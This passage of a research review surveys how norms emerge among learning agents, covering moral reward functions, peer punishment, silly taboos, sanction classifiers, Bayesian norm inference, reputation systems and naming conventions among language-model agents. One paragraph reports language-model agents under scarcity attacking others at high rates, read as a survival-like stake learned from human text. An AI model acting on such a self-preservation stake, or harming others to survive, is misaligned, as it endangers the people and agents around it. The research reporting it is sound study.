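The partner then learns to defect too, so defecting brings only 2 a round, which is worth 20 in the long run. But the first correction to the agent's estimate is only 0.01 × (2 + 36 − 40) = −0.02, and 700 rounds later the estimate is still about 30. The long-run return from defecting has halved although the agent has not changed its own behaviour, and the agent is acting on an outdated table. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the world stay fixed, because the other agents are updating their policies. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

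When several agents learn at once, each one's environment keeps changing, which invalidates the proofs that a single learner will settle on a good policy. Independent learners may never settle at all, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), though they often do well enough in practice. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that if the other agents stop learning, the environment becomes stable again and single-agent methods suffice. An experimenter can therefore freeze every agent but one and see whether the remaining learner finds a way to earn more reward by breaking the moral code.

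Some researchers save time by training a single network on the experience of all the agents, as in the 2021 study. The time saved is not worth it in research on norms, because agents that share a network will behave alike even if none of them has ever reacted to another's conduct.

Independent learners also miss opportunities that depend on the partner's response. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, steady cooperation yields 30 with these payoffs, while steady defection yields 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so even a purely selfish agent should cooperate with it. Yet small neural networks that learn independently tend to end up always defecting in the repeated game, as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Researchers got learners to discover tit-for-tat only by making each one account for how its actions affect what the other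 learns.

### Moral theories as reward functions

The baseline is a selfish agent, whose reward is simply its own payoff in the game. Tennant and colleagues compare it with agents that learn from an intrinsic reward, which each agent computes from a moral principle. If $r_M$ is the moral agent's payoff and $r_O$ its opponent's, the rewards are:

- **Utilitarian:** $r_M + r_O$.
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against an opponent that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
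- **Virtue-equality:** $1 - \dfrac{|r_M - r_O|}{r_M + r_O}$.
- **Virtue-kindness:** 5 for cooperating, and 0 otherwise.
- **Virtue-mixed:** half the equality reward plus half the kindness reward, with kindness scaled down to a maximum of 1.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these formulas turn the payoffs into quite different games:

| What happens in the round | Selfish | Utilitarian | Equality | Kindness |
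|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Only this agent cooperates | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 |
| Only this agent defects | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A utilitarian agent gets 1 more by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so it faces no dilemma. The same is true of the kind agent. The equality agent gets its highest reward whenever both players make the same choice, whether they both cooperate or both defect.

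Tennant and colleagues paired all six types with each other for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. Every agent could see both players' previous moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents always cooperated. They did well with each other, but the selfish agent exploited them in every run. When two equality agents played each other, they ended in mutual defection half the time, but with longer training they slowly moved to cooperation.

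The deontological agent's generosity is odd because its norm does not require it. Once the opponent has defected, cooperating and defecting both earn a reward of 0, so the agent's steady cooperation with a permanent defector seems to come from how the program breaks ties. An agent with a norm of punishing defectors might have fared much better, but Tennant and colleagues leave that case open.

Each of the other two games removes one of the two motives for defecting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents (1 each), so an agent defects only out of greed, to get 5 instead of 4 when its partner cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives both agents their highest reward (5 each), so an agent defects only out of fear that its partner will. Selfish agents cooperated more in both games, reaching mutual cooperation with the four cooperative types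 in over 40% of runs of the Volunteer's Dilemma and over 55% of runs of the Stag Hunt.

The selfish agents often played badly, so the payoffs alone don't explain their behaviour. A selfish agent facing a partner that always cooperates should always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt. It did neither reliably, and in the Stag Hunt it exploited such partners in up to 43% of runs, earning 4 points instead of 5. This is probably because all agents begin by acting at random. Against a random partner, cooperating and defecting both earn 3 on average in these two games, so early experience gives the agent little guidance, and it may never correct a bad habit. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a random partner earns 3 on average and cooperating earns 2, so early experience favours defection.

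The moral agents' results also depended on more than their aims. The equality agent learned slowly, so it produced less equality than the other moral types. The mixed agent behaved just like the kind one unless equality had a very high weight, which made it more defensive.

### Mixed populations and the choice of partner

Simulations with only two agents leave out partner choice. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) added it in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, using populations of 16 agents. They used the selfish type, four prosocial types (utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness) and an antisocial opposite of each prosocial type. For example, the anti-utilitarian agent is rewarded for minimizing the two players' total payoff, and the aggressive agent is rewarded for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each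 of the other eight.

In every episode, each agent looked at the others' latest moves, chose a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player received a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and its partner received 0. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to play. Training ran for 30,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

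Populations with a utilitarian or kind majority did best, with about 70% of players cooperating by the end. With a deontological majority the figure was 60%, even though the deontological agents themselves cooperated almost all the time. They had learned to pick aggressive and anti-utilitarian partners, who repeatedly defected against them. A deontological agent is penalized only for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest way for it to avoid the penalty is to choose only defectors as partners. Deontological agents obeyed their norm almost perfectly but earned the lowest game payoffs of any type, while the partners they chose earned high ones. They exploited a loophole to avoid breaking their norm and greatly reduced their own payoffs by doing so, whereas Hutchins expects agents to exploit loopholes for gain.

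Equality agents had the largest lasting effect on others. Selfish agents nearly always defected in most populations, and even among utilitarians their cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training. When equality agents were the majority, selfish agents cooperated about 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents' own cooperation rate, which was also about 40%. That explanation seems incomplete, since defecting earns a higher reward in a single round however often the partner cooperates. Equality agents gain by matching their partner's move, and if they learned to do so, selfish agents would have had a reason to cooperate. The population with an equality majority still cooperated less overall than those with utilitarian or kind majorities.

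### Rewarding agents for helping the worst-off

A utilitarian agent will accept a loss to the poorest member if others gain more. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, start instead from the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to whoever has least. Their agents, called RAWL·E, add a term $F$ to their ordinary reward after each action:

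$$F = \begin{cases} +0.4 & \text{if the lowest well-being in the group rises,}\\ 0 & \text{if it stays the same,}\\ -0.4 & \text{if it falls.}\end{cases}$$

In the experiments, the penalty applies when an agent passes up an action that would have helped the worst-off. Well-being is an estimate of how long an agent can survive on its current health and the berries it carries. Each agent can see everyone's well-being, which is a generous assumption.

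Four agents forage for berries on a grid and can eat them or throw them to each other. In the capabilities harvest, only short agents can see the berries on the ground and only tall agents can see those in the trees. In the allotment harvest, each agent can pick only from its own plot, and some plots produce more than others. The comparison agents are ordinary learners that also get a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. To make the comparison fairer, Woodgate and colleagues gave the RAWL·E agents slightly smaller rewards for finding and eating berries.

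The agents record their behaviour as if-then rules, and a rule counts as a norm once 90% of them have adopted it, which in a group of four means all of them. One such norm was to throw a berry when the agent is healthy, has a moderate supply and sees a neighbour doing badly. RAWL·E agents used norms of this kind more often than the comparison group did. The averages for the allotment harvest over 2,000 episodes were:

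| | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The differences in well-being are statistically significant, while those in berries eaten are not. The gain in survival is significant but tiny. The capabilities harvest gave similar results with smaller differences. It is no great surprise that agents with a reward for raising the lowest well-being did raise it. The increase in total well-being is more informative, because nothing in the extra reward asked for it. (How to combine such measures into one score for a society is a separate problem.)

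### Whether a moral reward assumes the answer

If the experiment is meant to discover which morality works, putting one into the agents beforehand seems like cheating. An agent that gets 5 points for cooperating will cooperate, and the experimenter learns nothing about morality from watching it.

Woodgate and colleagues deliberately build a principle into their agents. They argue that agents that learn norms from what others already do may perpetuate an unjust society, because a practice isn't right just because it exists. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, defend building in morality on different grounds. Without promoting any one moral framework, they regard their simulations as a form of computational philosophy, in which a researcher gives agents a morality and observes how it affects a society, including one whose other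 members hold different views.

This second defence succeeds when the outcome does not follow from the reward. Nobody would have read off from the deontological formula that its followers would seek out aggressors, or from the equality formula that its followers would do more than utilitarians to reform selfish neighbours. It doesn't rescue the finding that kind agents are kind. And neither defence justifies using moral agents to test a moral code. Six utilitarians in the public goods game would contribute everything under an empty code, since each token they give adds 0.5 to the group total that they are trying to maximise. A search over codes would then give top marks to a blank page. For Hutchins's purpose, selfish learners, or learners with unrelated goals of their own, are the better default, and moral rewards are most useful as a comparison. (An experimenter can also let an evolutionary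 search choose the rewards, but then has to choose what that search selects for.)

### Learners without a past and agents raised on human text

A language-model agent begins with a great deal of knowledge about other agents and fairness, whereas the agents described so far begin with none. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training on human text. In most simulated societies these weights don't change during the simulation, so the agent adapts only through the text it receives, such as instructions, messages and notes on past rounds.

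Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, distinguish two sources of what such an agent appears to care about. The experimenter can put a stake into the prompt, for instance by telling agents to maximise their points. Other stakes come from training, which leads the model to act as though something matters even though no one told it so. In one simulation they discuss, agents were told only that they would die if their energy ran out. Several models often abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone, and under extreme scarcity the strongest models attacked others at rates of over 80%. Anagnou and Salge interpret this as a survival-like stake learned from human writing about death, though they consider the evidence for it weaker than the evidence for conformity.

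The inherited norms are not always robust. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), language-model agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, and often abandoned the moral choice, particularly when it lowered their payoff. Further training can remove the cooperative habits. Piche and colleagues trained several open models by reinforcement learning, each on its own reward. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide coins that are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other. Neither knows at first which of them values the coins more, so they exchange messages before making their demands. If they are honest and give every coin to the player who values them more, each earns about 50 a round on average, because the roles change. After training, the agents told each other the truth but then both demanded every coin, which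 left each with an average of 27.5 a round.

Rewarding each agent for the sum of both payoffs, as with the utilitarians, raised the average to 49.9. But when these cooperators met greedy agents, they got 17.5 and the greedy agents got 50.6. A third method, Advantage Alignment, takes the partner's interests into account according to how well the agent itself has been doing. Its agents earned 41.6 with each other and 26.2 against greedy ones, who got 30.0, but 2 of 8 training runs still produced greedy agents. The same trade-off between generosity and safety therefore appears in large language models as in Tennant and colleagues' small table-based agents, even though the language models started out inclined to cooperate.

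Moral rewards can also change how language models behave. Tennant and colleagues describe a model that learned a moral policy in the prisoner's dilemma and carried it over to four other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games resemble the training game too closely to show that the model had learned anything general. The model tended to answer unrelated questions with the action words from its training when the format was similar, which supports the objection.

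Language-model agents have trouble with norms they did not learn in training. In *NormGym* (2026), agents had to work out an unfamiliar community's norms by taking part. They learned only from their own violations, not from watching others follow or break the rules, and training barely helped. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed a newcomer in a debating community that shared its reasoning only with members who followed an arbitrary norm. The models also copied unnecessary behaviour, even when it carried an explicit penalty, whereas children copy such behaviour less when it puts them at a disadvantage. Agents like these could make a pointless rule look well established.

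Experiments with agents that learn from scratch can show that a given world and set of rewards are enough to produce a norm without human culture, although the experimenter still chooses the rewards. They can't show that human norms arose that way. Experiments with language-model agents can show whether a group keeps, changes or drops human norms in a new setting, but not how such norms first arise.

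Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that apply to both. First, behaviour in the group should become more uniform. Second, that uniformity should generally disappear when the experimenter removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other, unless the agents have already internalised the rule. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions should sometimes settle on different rules, since the situation may be forcing a result that is always the same. Selfish learners that all stop contributing to the public pool pass only the first test. For language models, Anagnou and Salge also recommend comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, and with and without a stated payoff, to trace whether a stake came from the original text, later training or the experimenter's prompt.

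## Letting norms emerge from punishment, observation and talk

Selfish learners stop contributing to the public pool because nothing happens to those who stop. An experimenter can change that without writing any rule, by letting them punish each other.

### The arithmetic of peer punishment

Punishment adds a second stage to the public goods game with six players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.5. Once everyone has seen the contributions, each player may spend tokens to punish others, and every token spent takes 3 from the target. A player who keeps all 10 tokens gains 7.5 compared with contributing them. If two others each spend 1 token to punish that player, the free-rider loses 6 and is still 1.5 ahead. If three do, the free-rider loses 9 and would have done better to contribute.

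The punishment costs the group more than the offence did. One free-rider lowers the group's total from 90 tokens to 85, while three punishers spend 3 tokens and destroy another 9. The group recovers those 12 tokens only if the offender then contributes for three rounds.

Contributors also have too few tokens to deter everyone when free-riders are common. With two contributors and four free-riders, deterring all four takes 12 tokens, but the two contributors have only 10 between them after the pool's payout. Under these rules, two contributors can't establish a norm through punishment, although contributors can defend one that most players already follow.

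People punish free-riders anyway. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which participants paid to punish free-riders in a two-stage game like this one. When they played repeatedly, the possibility of punishment raised average contributions.

Selfish learners have less reason to punish. When a free-rider starts contributing, every other player gains 2.5 tokens a round, including those who spent nothing on punishment. A player who leaves the punishing to three others gains the same 2.5 tokens and keeps the token it would have spent. Punishing is therefore a contribution to a public good, and researchers call leaving it to others second-order free-riding.

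One possible remedy is a metanorm, an informal rule about how to enforce norms, such as "punish anyone who fails to punish". Spending one token on this punishment takes 3 from a player who saved only 1 by not punishing. But somebody has to spend that token, so enforcing the metanorm raises the same problem. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) reports that metanorms differ substantially between human societies, which suggests that people learn them. Designers of simulations usually avoid the problem by rewarding agents for punishing or by making punishment automatic.

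### A poisonous berry and a pointless taboo

In the world of Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the offender pays the punisher. Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, look for berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only after 100 steps, when every further berry becomes worth 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has done many other things, so it struggles to learn which berry caused the harm. (Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem.)

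Agents can also fire a punishing beam, which costs the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

1. **No rule.** Punishing another agent never pays.
2. **One taboo.** An agent that eats a pink berry immediately changes colour in the eyes of all the others, though it can't see its own mark. Whoever hits a marked agent receives the 35 points that the target loses, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.
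3. **Two taboos.** The same happens to an agent that eats a certain harmless berry. Köster and colleagues call this second taboo a silly rule.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a rule, but they did when pink berries were taboo, and the group earned more points even after subtracting those lost through punishment. The agents first stopped shooting unmarked agents, since doing so only lost them points. Then they became better at catching marked ones, and only after that did they eat fewer taboo berries.

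The silly rule, a second taboo on a harmless berry, made this learning faster. Early in training, groups with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and punished each other more than groups with one taboo did. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries, although twice as many kinds were forbidden, and spent less time poisoned.

Köster and colleagues' explanation is that an agent enforces every rule in the same way, by chasing a marked agent and hitting it, but must learn to recognise each forbidden berry to comply. A second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise punishing. As the punishers improve, the penalty comes more quickly and reliably after an agent eats a forbidden berry, so the offender can connect the two.

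Differences between populations support this explanation. Among 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.5) and narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also placed individual trained agents in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry and to shoot the marked agent.

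The benefit to the group's total reward was temporary. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and after correction for multiple tests, the groups with two taboos earned significantly more only in the third and fourth. A silly rule keeps lowering the group's reward because agents pass up harmless food and each punishment takes 20 points from the group, the value of five berries. The researchers did not try repealing the rule once the agents had learned to punish, though that would be a natural step.

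In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the same team argues that only a model of learning could have produced the result. Players in a game defined by a payoff table already know how to punish, so extra practice would not help them.

The designers, not the agents, chose the forbidden berries for both taboos, and the program marked the offenders. Köster and colleagues compare this marking to medieval Iceland, where a law speaker declared people outlaws and anyone could then take their property. Their experiment shows how a group can learn to enforce and obey a rule, but not how the rule arises.

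### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulations in which no behaviour counts as an offence until agents start punishing it.

They add a public record of sanctions to the Markov game. Agent $i$ has a sanctioning opportunity whenever it is close enough to zap agent $j$ with a beam. The record shows disapproval if it fires and approval if it doesn't. Every agent then receives an entry $(i, j, c, z)$, where $c$ is what agent $i$ saw and $z$ is 1 for a zap and 0 otherwise. The researchers suggest thinking of this record as very efficient gossip or a shared database.

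Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network $\Psi$ that looks at the scene and estimates whether the group would punish the agent in view. The agent then receives an extra reward:

$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c) \ge 0.5,\\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi(c) < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{if it does not zap.}\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$. The extra reward represents a motive to disapprove of whatever one's group disapproves of, which the researchers also attribute to people. It also makes second-order free-riding much less tempting, because an agent that leaves the punishing to others misses out on $\alpha$.

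This arrangement can turn an accident into a rule. Suppose that half of all encounters are with grey agents and half with red ones, and that untrained agents happen to zap grey agents 4% of the time and red agents 1% of the time. The classifier's training gives the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight. Grey agents make up 80% of the punished cases and 49% of the unpunished ones, so the classifier's estimates are roughly

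$$\Psi(\text{grey}) = \frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.49} = 0.62, \qquad \Psi(\text{red}) = \frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.51} = 0.28.$$

Every agent now earns $\alpha$ for zapping a grey agent and loses $\beta$ for zapping a red one, so agents zap grey agents more often and the pattern grows stronger. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

They tested it in two games that offer several ways to cooperate. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green ones. All of them would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so grey agents are mostly free-riders. In the other game, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if agents clean up more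 of one kind than the other. In both games, the group has to settle on one project and then get its members to work on it.

Groups with the classifier did better at both tasks than ordinary learners. In Allelopathic Harvest, a single colour came to make up more than half the berries on average over 20 runs. In Cleanup, over 10 runs, the agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. Total reward rose in both games, even after the researchers subtracted the reward agents lost to punishment. The agents zapped each other about as often as before in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they zapped. They punished free-riders and agents that planted the second most common colour more than agents that planted the dominant one. This pattern of punishment is much better evidence of a norm than a count of how many agents plant red.

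The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time, using Cleanup and ten runs for each change:

- **Letting the classifier learn throughout.** Normally they froze it after 50 million steps. Without the freeze, group reward shot up early and then fell quickly. One possible reason is that once an offence disappears, the classifier receives no more examples of it and forgets that it was an offence, so the offence returns. Another is that agents at first still punish cooperators by accident, and the classifier learns to recommend this.
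- **Using only sanctions that the agent itself observes.** Groups still did better than ordinary learners but not as well as with the public record.
- **Setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.9.** Group reward fell slightly.

The most serious weakness seems to be that the agents' classifiers have to be frozen after 50 million steps. If the world changed after that, the agents could not learn to disapprove of anything new. The classifier also works from a single image, so it can only learn norms whose violations are visible, which is why the agents change colour.

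The bandwagon doesn't reliably lead to a good norm either. In some runs, the agents happened to plant a lot of blue berries early on and punished those who didn't, and the group settled on blue, which none of them preferred.

### Paying for the jobs nobody wants

Punishing free-riders is not enough when a society needs several kinds of work and some of them earn nothing. Yaman and colleagues simulate this on a grid where each agent interacts with its eight neighbours and repeatedly chooses one of four roles. Foragers earn a modest income alone. Hunters earn more, but only if enough of their neighbours hunt too. Cleaners remove waste that would reduce everyone's income, and soldiers prevent raids, but neither role earns anything. Selfish learners all became foragers, because at least five agents would have had to try hunting at once to discover that it earned more.

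Sanctions in this model transfer income between agents. A norm is a table with one entry for each pair of roles, which fixes how much an agent in one role gives to, or takes from, a neighbour in another. In an environment with moderate waste and frequent raids, one successful norm had three rules:

1. Hunters take 2.28 from foragers.
2. Hunters give 0.57 to cleaners.
3. Hunters give 0.42 to soldiers.

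The fine on foragers pushes agents into hunting, and the hunters then pay wages for cleaning and defence. Groups with such norms earned more than groups of altruists, whose members tried to maximise their neighbours' income. Of all the methods compared, the groups with norms came closest to the result of a program that assigned everyone's role directly.

The agents chose their roles, but they did not choose the norm. A search program started from a random table, altered it, let a new group learn under the altered version, and kept the change if it raised

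$$\text{average group payoff} - \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The agents applied the table automatically, so second-order free-riding was impossible. The simulation is really a small outer loop, with a division of labour that emerges inside it. (In other work, agents breed explicit rules of their own by genetic algorithm.)

In the simplest environment, with no waste or raids, searches without the penalty on the number of rules ended with more than eight rules on average, and the sets mostly differed from run to run. With the penalty, every search ended with just one rule, either that hunters fine foragers or that foragers pay hunters. The method was less dependable in a second game about a shared pasture. In two of its five environments, few searches with the penalty found a norm that kept the pasture alive (4 of 30 in one and 7 of 30 in the other).

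### Inferring norms by watching others

People learn many norms by noticing what others avoid, without ever being punished. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn norms in a similar way. Each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, and tries to infer those norms from what the others do. For example, an agent that walks past an apple it would have benefited from may be following a norm.

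The world combines an orchard, a river that needs cleaning and plots of land that belong to individual agents. The researchers list 68 candidate norms of two types:

- A **prohibition** forbids an action with a certain result, such as moving onto a cell that holds an apple and lies on someone else's land.
- An **obligation** has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps.

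The learner starts with a belief of 0.05 in each candidate and updates it after every action $a$ that it observes. For a norm $\nu$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\nu \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu)}{P(a \mid \nu)\,P(\nu) + P(a \mid \text{not } \nu)\,\big(1 - P(\nu)\big)}.$$

The learner therefore needs to know how likely the action would be with and without the norm. It assumes that others choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to them. In a simplified example with the rule against taking apples from other agents' land, the observed agent can only take an apple or leave it. An apple is worth 1, and breaking a norm subtracts 1. Without the norm, taking is worth 1 and leaving 0, so the agent leaves the apple with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. With the norm, both options are worth 0, so the probability rises to 0.5.

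Each apple left alone multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86. The odds start at 0.05 to 0.95, or 0.053. After one observation they are 0.098, which corresponds to a belief of 0.09. More observations give:

| What the learner has seen | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 |
| 1 apple left alone | 0.09 |
| 5 apples left alone | 0.54 |
| 10 apples left alone | 0.963 |
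| 10 left alone, then 1 taken | 0.947 |

In the experiments with a single learner, the agent obeys a norm once its belief in the norm reaches 0.95. Ten acts of restraint are enough to reach this threshold, and a single theft then takes the belief back below it. Seeing others obey makes an agent obey, and its obedience gives newcomers further evidence of the norm. A few violations can spread doubt in the same way.

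One learner placed among three experienced agents picked up most of their five norms within 300 steps, whereas learning norms by trial and error takes millions. By the end of an episode it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty and the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions. It also doubted a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

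Obligations were also harder to pass on than prohibitions. When new agents replaced old ones that died, a limit on eating apples survived even if agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations disappeared even if they lived for 600. New agents can learn a general prohibition from everyone at any time, but a new cleaner can learn from only one older cleaner, and only when the river is dirty.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran a simulation in which three agents started with no established norms. The agents tried out rules they partly believed in, saw each other comply, and converged on a shared set. Many of these rules were useless, such as not moving while facing east. The agents incurred an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in, useful or not, so they had no reason to drop a pointless one.

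This method explains how agents can learn what a norm requires, but it assumes that they want to comply. Selfish agents would need another motive, such as the threat of sanctions, and those sanctions would also be evidence that the norm exists.

### Adding hints and messages to sanctions

People usually complain or look annoyed before they do anything more severe. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) examine the effect of these milder reactions using a framework called Nest. They simulate a pandemic in which 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start, move between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. Healthy agents can respond in three ways to an infected agent in a public place. A sanction forces it into quarantine. A "tell" states that its behaviour breaks the norm and may lead to quarantine. A hint, such as a cold manner, leaves it to infer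 the same thing.

The agents learn by Q-learning. They treat a tell as a possible sanction with half the weight of a real one, and a hint as one with 30% of the weight. To keep the total amount of feedback equal, the researchers gave the sanctions-only society a 38% rate of sanctions, and the other communicating societies 20% sanctions plus 18% of something milder. The averages over 20 runs were:

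| Society | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Goal satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactions | 46.3% | 41.0% | 82.4% | 0.19 |
| Sanctions only | 77.6% | 19.8% | 36.7% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions and tells | 76.3% | 20.8% | 35.3% | 0.26 |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67.1% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 0.23 |
| Sanctions and hints (Nest) | 97.5% | 2.1% | 93.6% | 0.31 |

By the usual test, with the threshold at 90% of agents, staying at home when infected became a norm in every society except the one without reactions. Vaccination became a norm only in the society with hints.

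The result for hints is striking but hard to interpret. Agents in that society receive both an immediate emotional reward or penalty and a warning about the future, while tells provide only the warning and expressed emotions provide only the immediate reward or penalty. The combination may matter more than the subtlety of a hint. Vaccination rates under sanctions are also oddly low, possibly because the clinic counts as a public place, so an agent that looks ill risks quarantine by going there. If so, part of the benefit of hints comes from undoing a side effect of the rule.

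The messages called tells made almost no difference, although messages do seem to help people cooperate. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) compared punishment, messages and both together in a public goods game, with human players and with simulated agents. According to Tzeng and colleagues, the combination produced higher and more stable cooperation.

The researchers built the norm against infected agents in public places into Nest from the start, so it did not emerge there. They also made all messages honest and let agents share what they learned in a single policy. If agents could make false threats, their society might well do worse with talk than without it.

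### Reputation instead of punishment

Agents can also put pressure on an offender by refusing to help it later, which does not reduce their own rewards. This requires a reputation system and a norm that determines which actions earn a good reputation.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested several such norms on 500 Q-learners. The program repeatedly pairs agents at random for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each agent sees only its own reputation and its partner's. The norm then assigns a new reputation to each player, based on what it did and on its partner's reputation:

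| Norm | Cooperate with good | Defect against good | Cooperate with bad | Defect against bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

Image Score simply rewards cooperation, so an agent that refuses to cooperate with a defector gets a bad reputation, and others then refuse to cooperate with that agent. The two successful norms treat defection against a bad partner as justified.

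Cooperation has a tipping point under these two norms, and a simpler game shows why. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by helping and gains 3 by being helped, and that each agent has one chance to help and then one chance to be helped. A fraction $p$ of the population helps only partners in good standing, and everyone else helps nobody. A good reputation is then worth $3p$ points on average, so an agent gains from helping a good partner only if $p$ is above one third. Learners drift towards defection below that point and move quickly towards cooperation above it. Chiva Gil found that Stern Judging needs fewer discriminating agents than Simple Standing to reach the tipping point. The learning algorithm also matters, and Chiva Gil argues that earlier studies underestimated reputation partly because of the algorithms they used.

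A central program assigns all the reputations in this experiment, so everyone agrees on them. If observers form their own opinions, one may think a refusal was justified while another thinks it was an offence, and unjustified punishment spreads. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) studies a different problem, in which a learning program chooses the reputation norm for a whole population but has data on only a sample of its interactions. Early results show that the program can sustain high cooperation, and that it does so better with a larger sample. The paper also reports that the norms implicit in many language models are inconsistent and could undermine cooperation if a population adopted them.

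### Conventions among language-model agents

Language-model agents can reach agreement without punishment or reputation when their interests coincide. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 to 200 agents played a naming game. The program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a shared list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

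The populations nevertheless settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents showed no initial preference for them, so the bias arose from the interactions. Small groups of agents that always used a different name could convert the whole population once they reached a critical size.

The agents had nothing to gain by deviating, so these are conventions, not essential norms. The bias still matters, because an experimenter who finds no bias in a single agent can't conclude that a thousand copies will develop none.

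### What the designers supplied

None of these norms emerged from nothing. Each experiment gave the agents some part of a normative system and let them work out the rest:

| Work | What the designers supplied | What the agents worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | The taboos, visible marks, a payment for punishing offenders | How to punish and what to avoid |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | A public record, visible signs of past behaviour, a reward for punishing with the group | What to punish, and which project to support |
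| Yaman and colleagues | Automatic sanctions and a search for the best ones | Which role to take |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | 68 candidate norms and a motive to comply | Which norms to believe in |
| Tzeng and colleagues | A starting norm, honest communication, weights for each reaction | When to isolate and whether to get vaccinated |
| Chiva Gil | The reputation norm and a central program to apply it | Whether to cooperate with good and bad partners |
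| Ashery and colleagues | A list of names and a reward for matching | Which name to use |

Most rows include a motive to enforce or comply with a norm, often a reward that doesn't depend on whether the norm is good. The same motive will therefore support a bad norm. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or deeply unfair norms.

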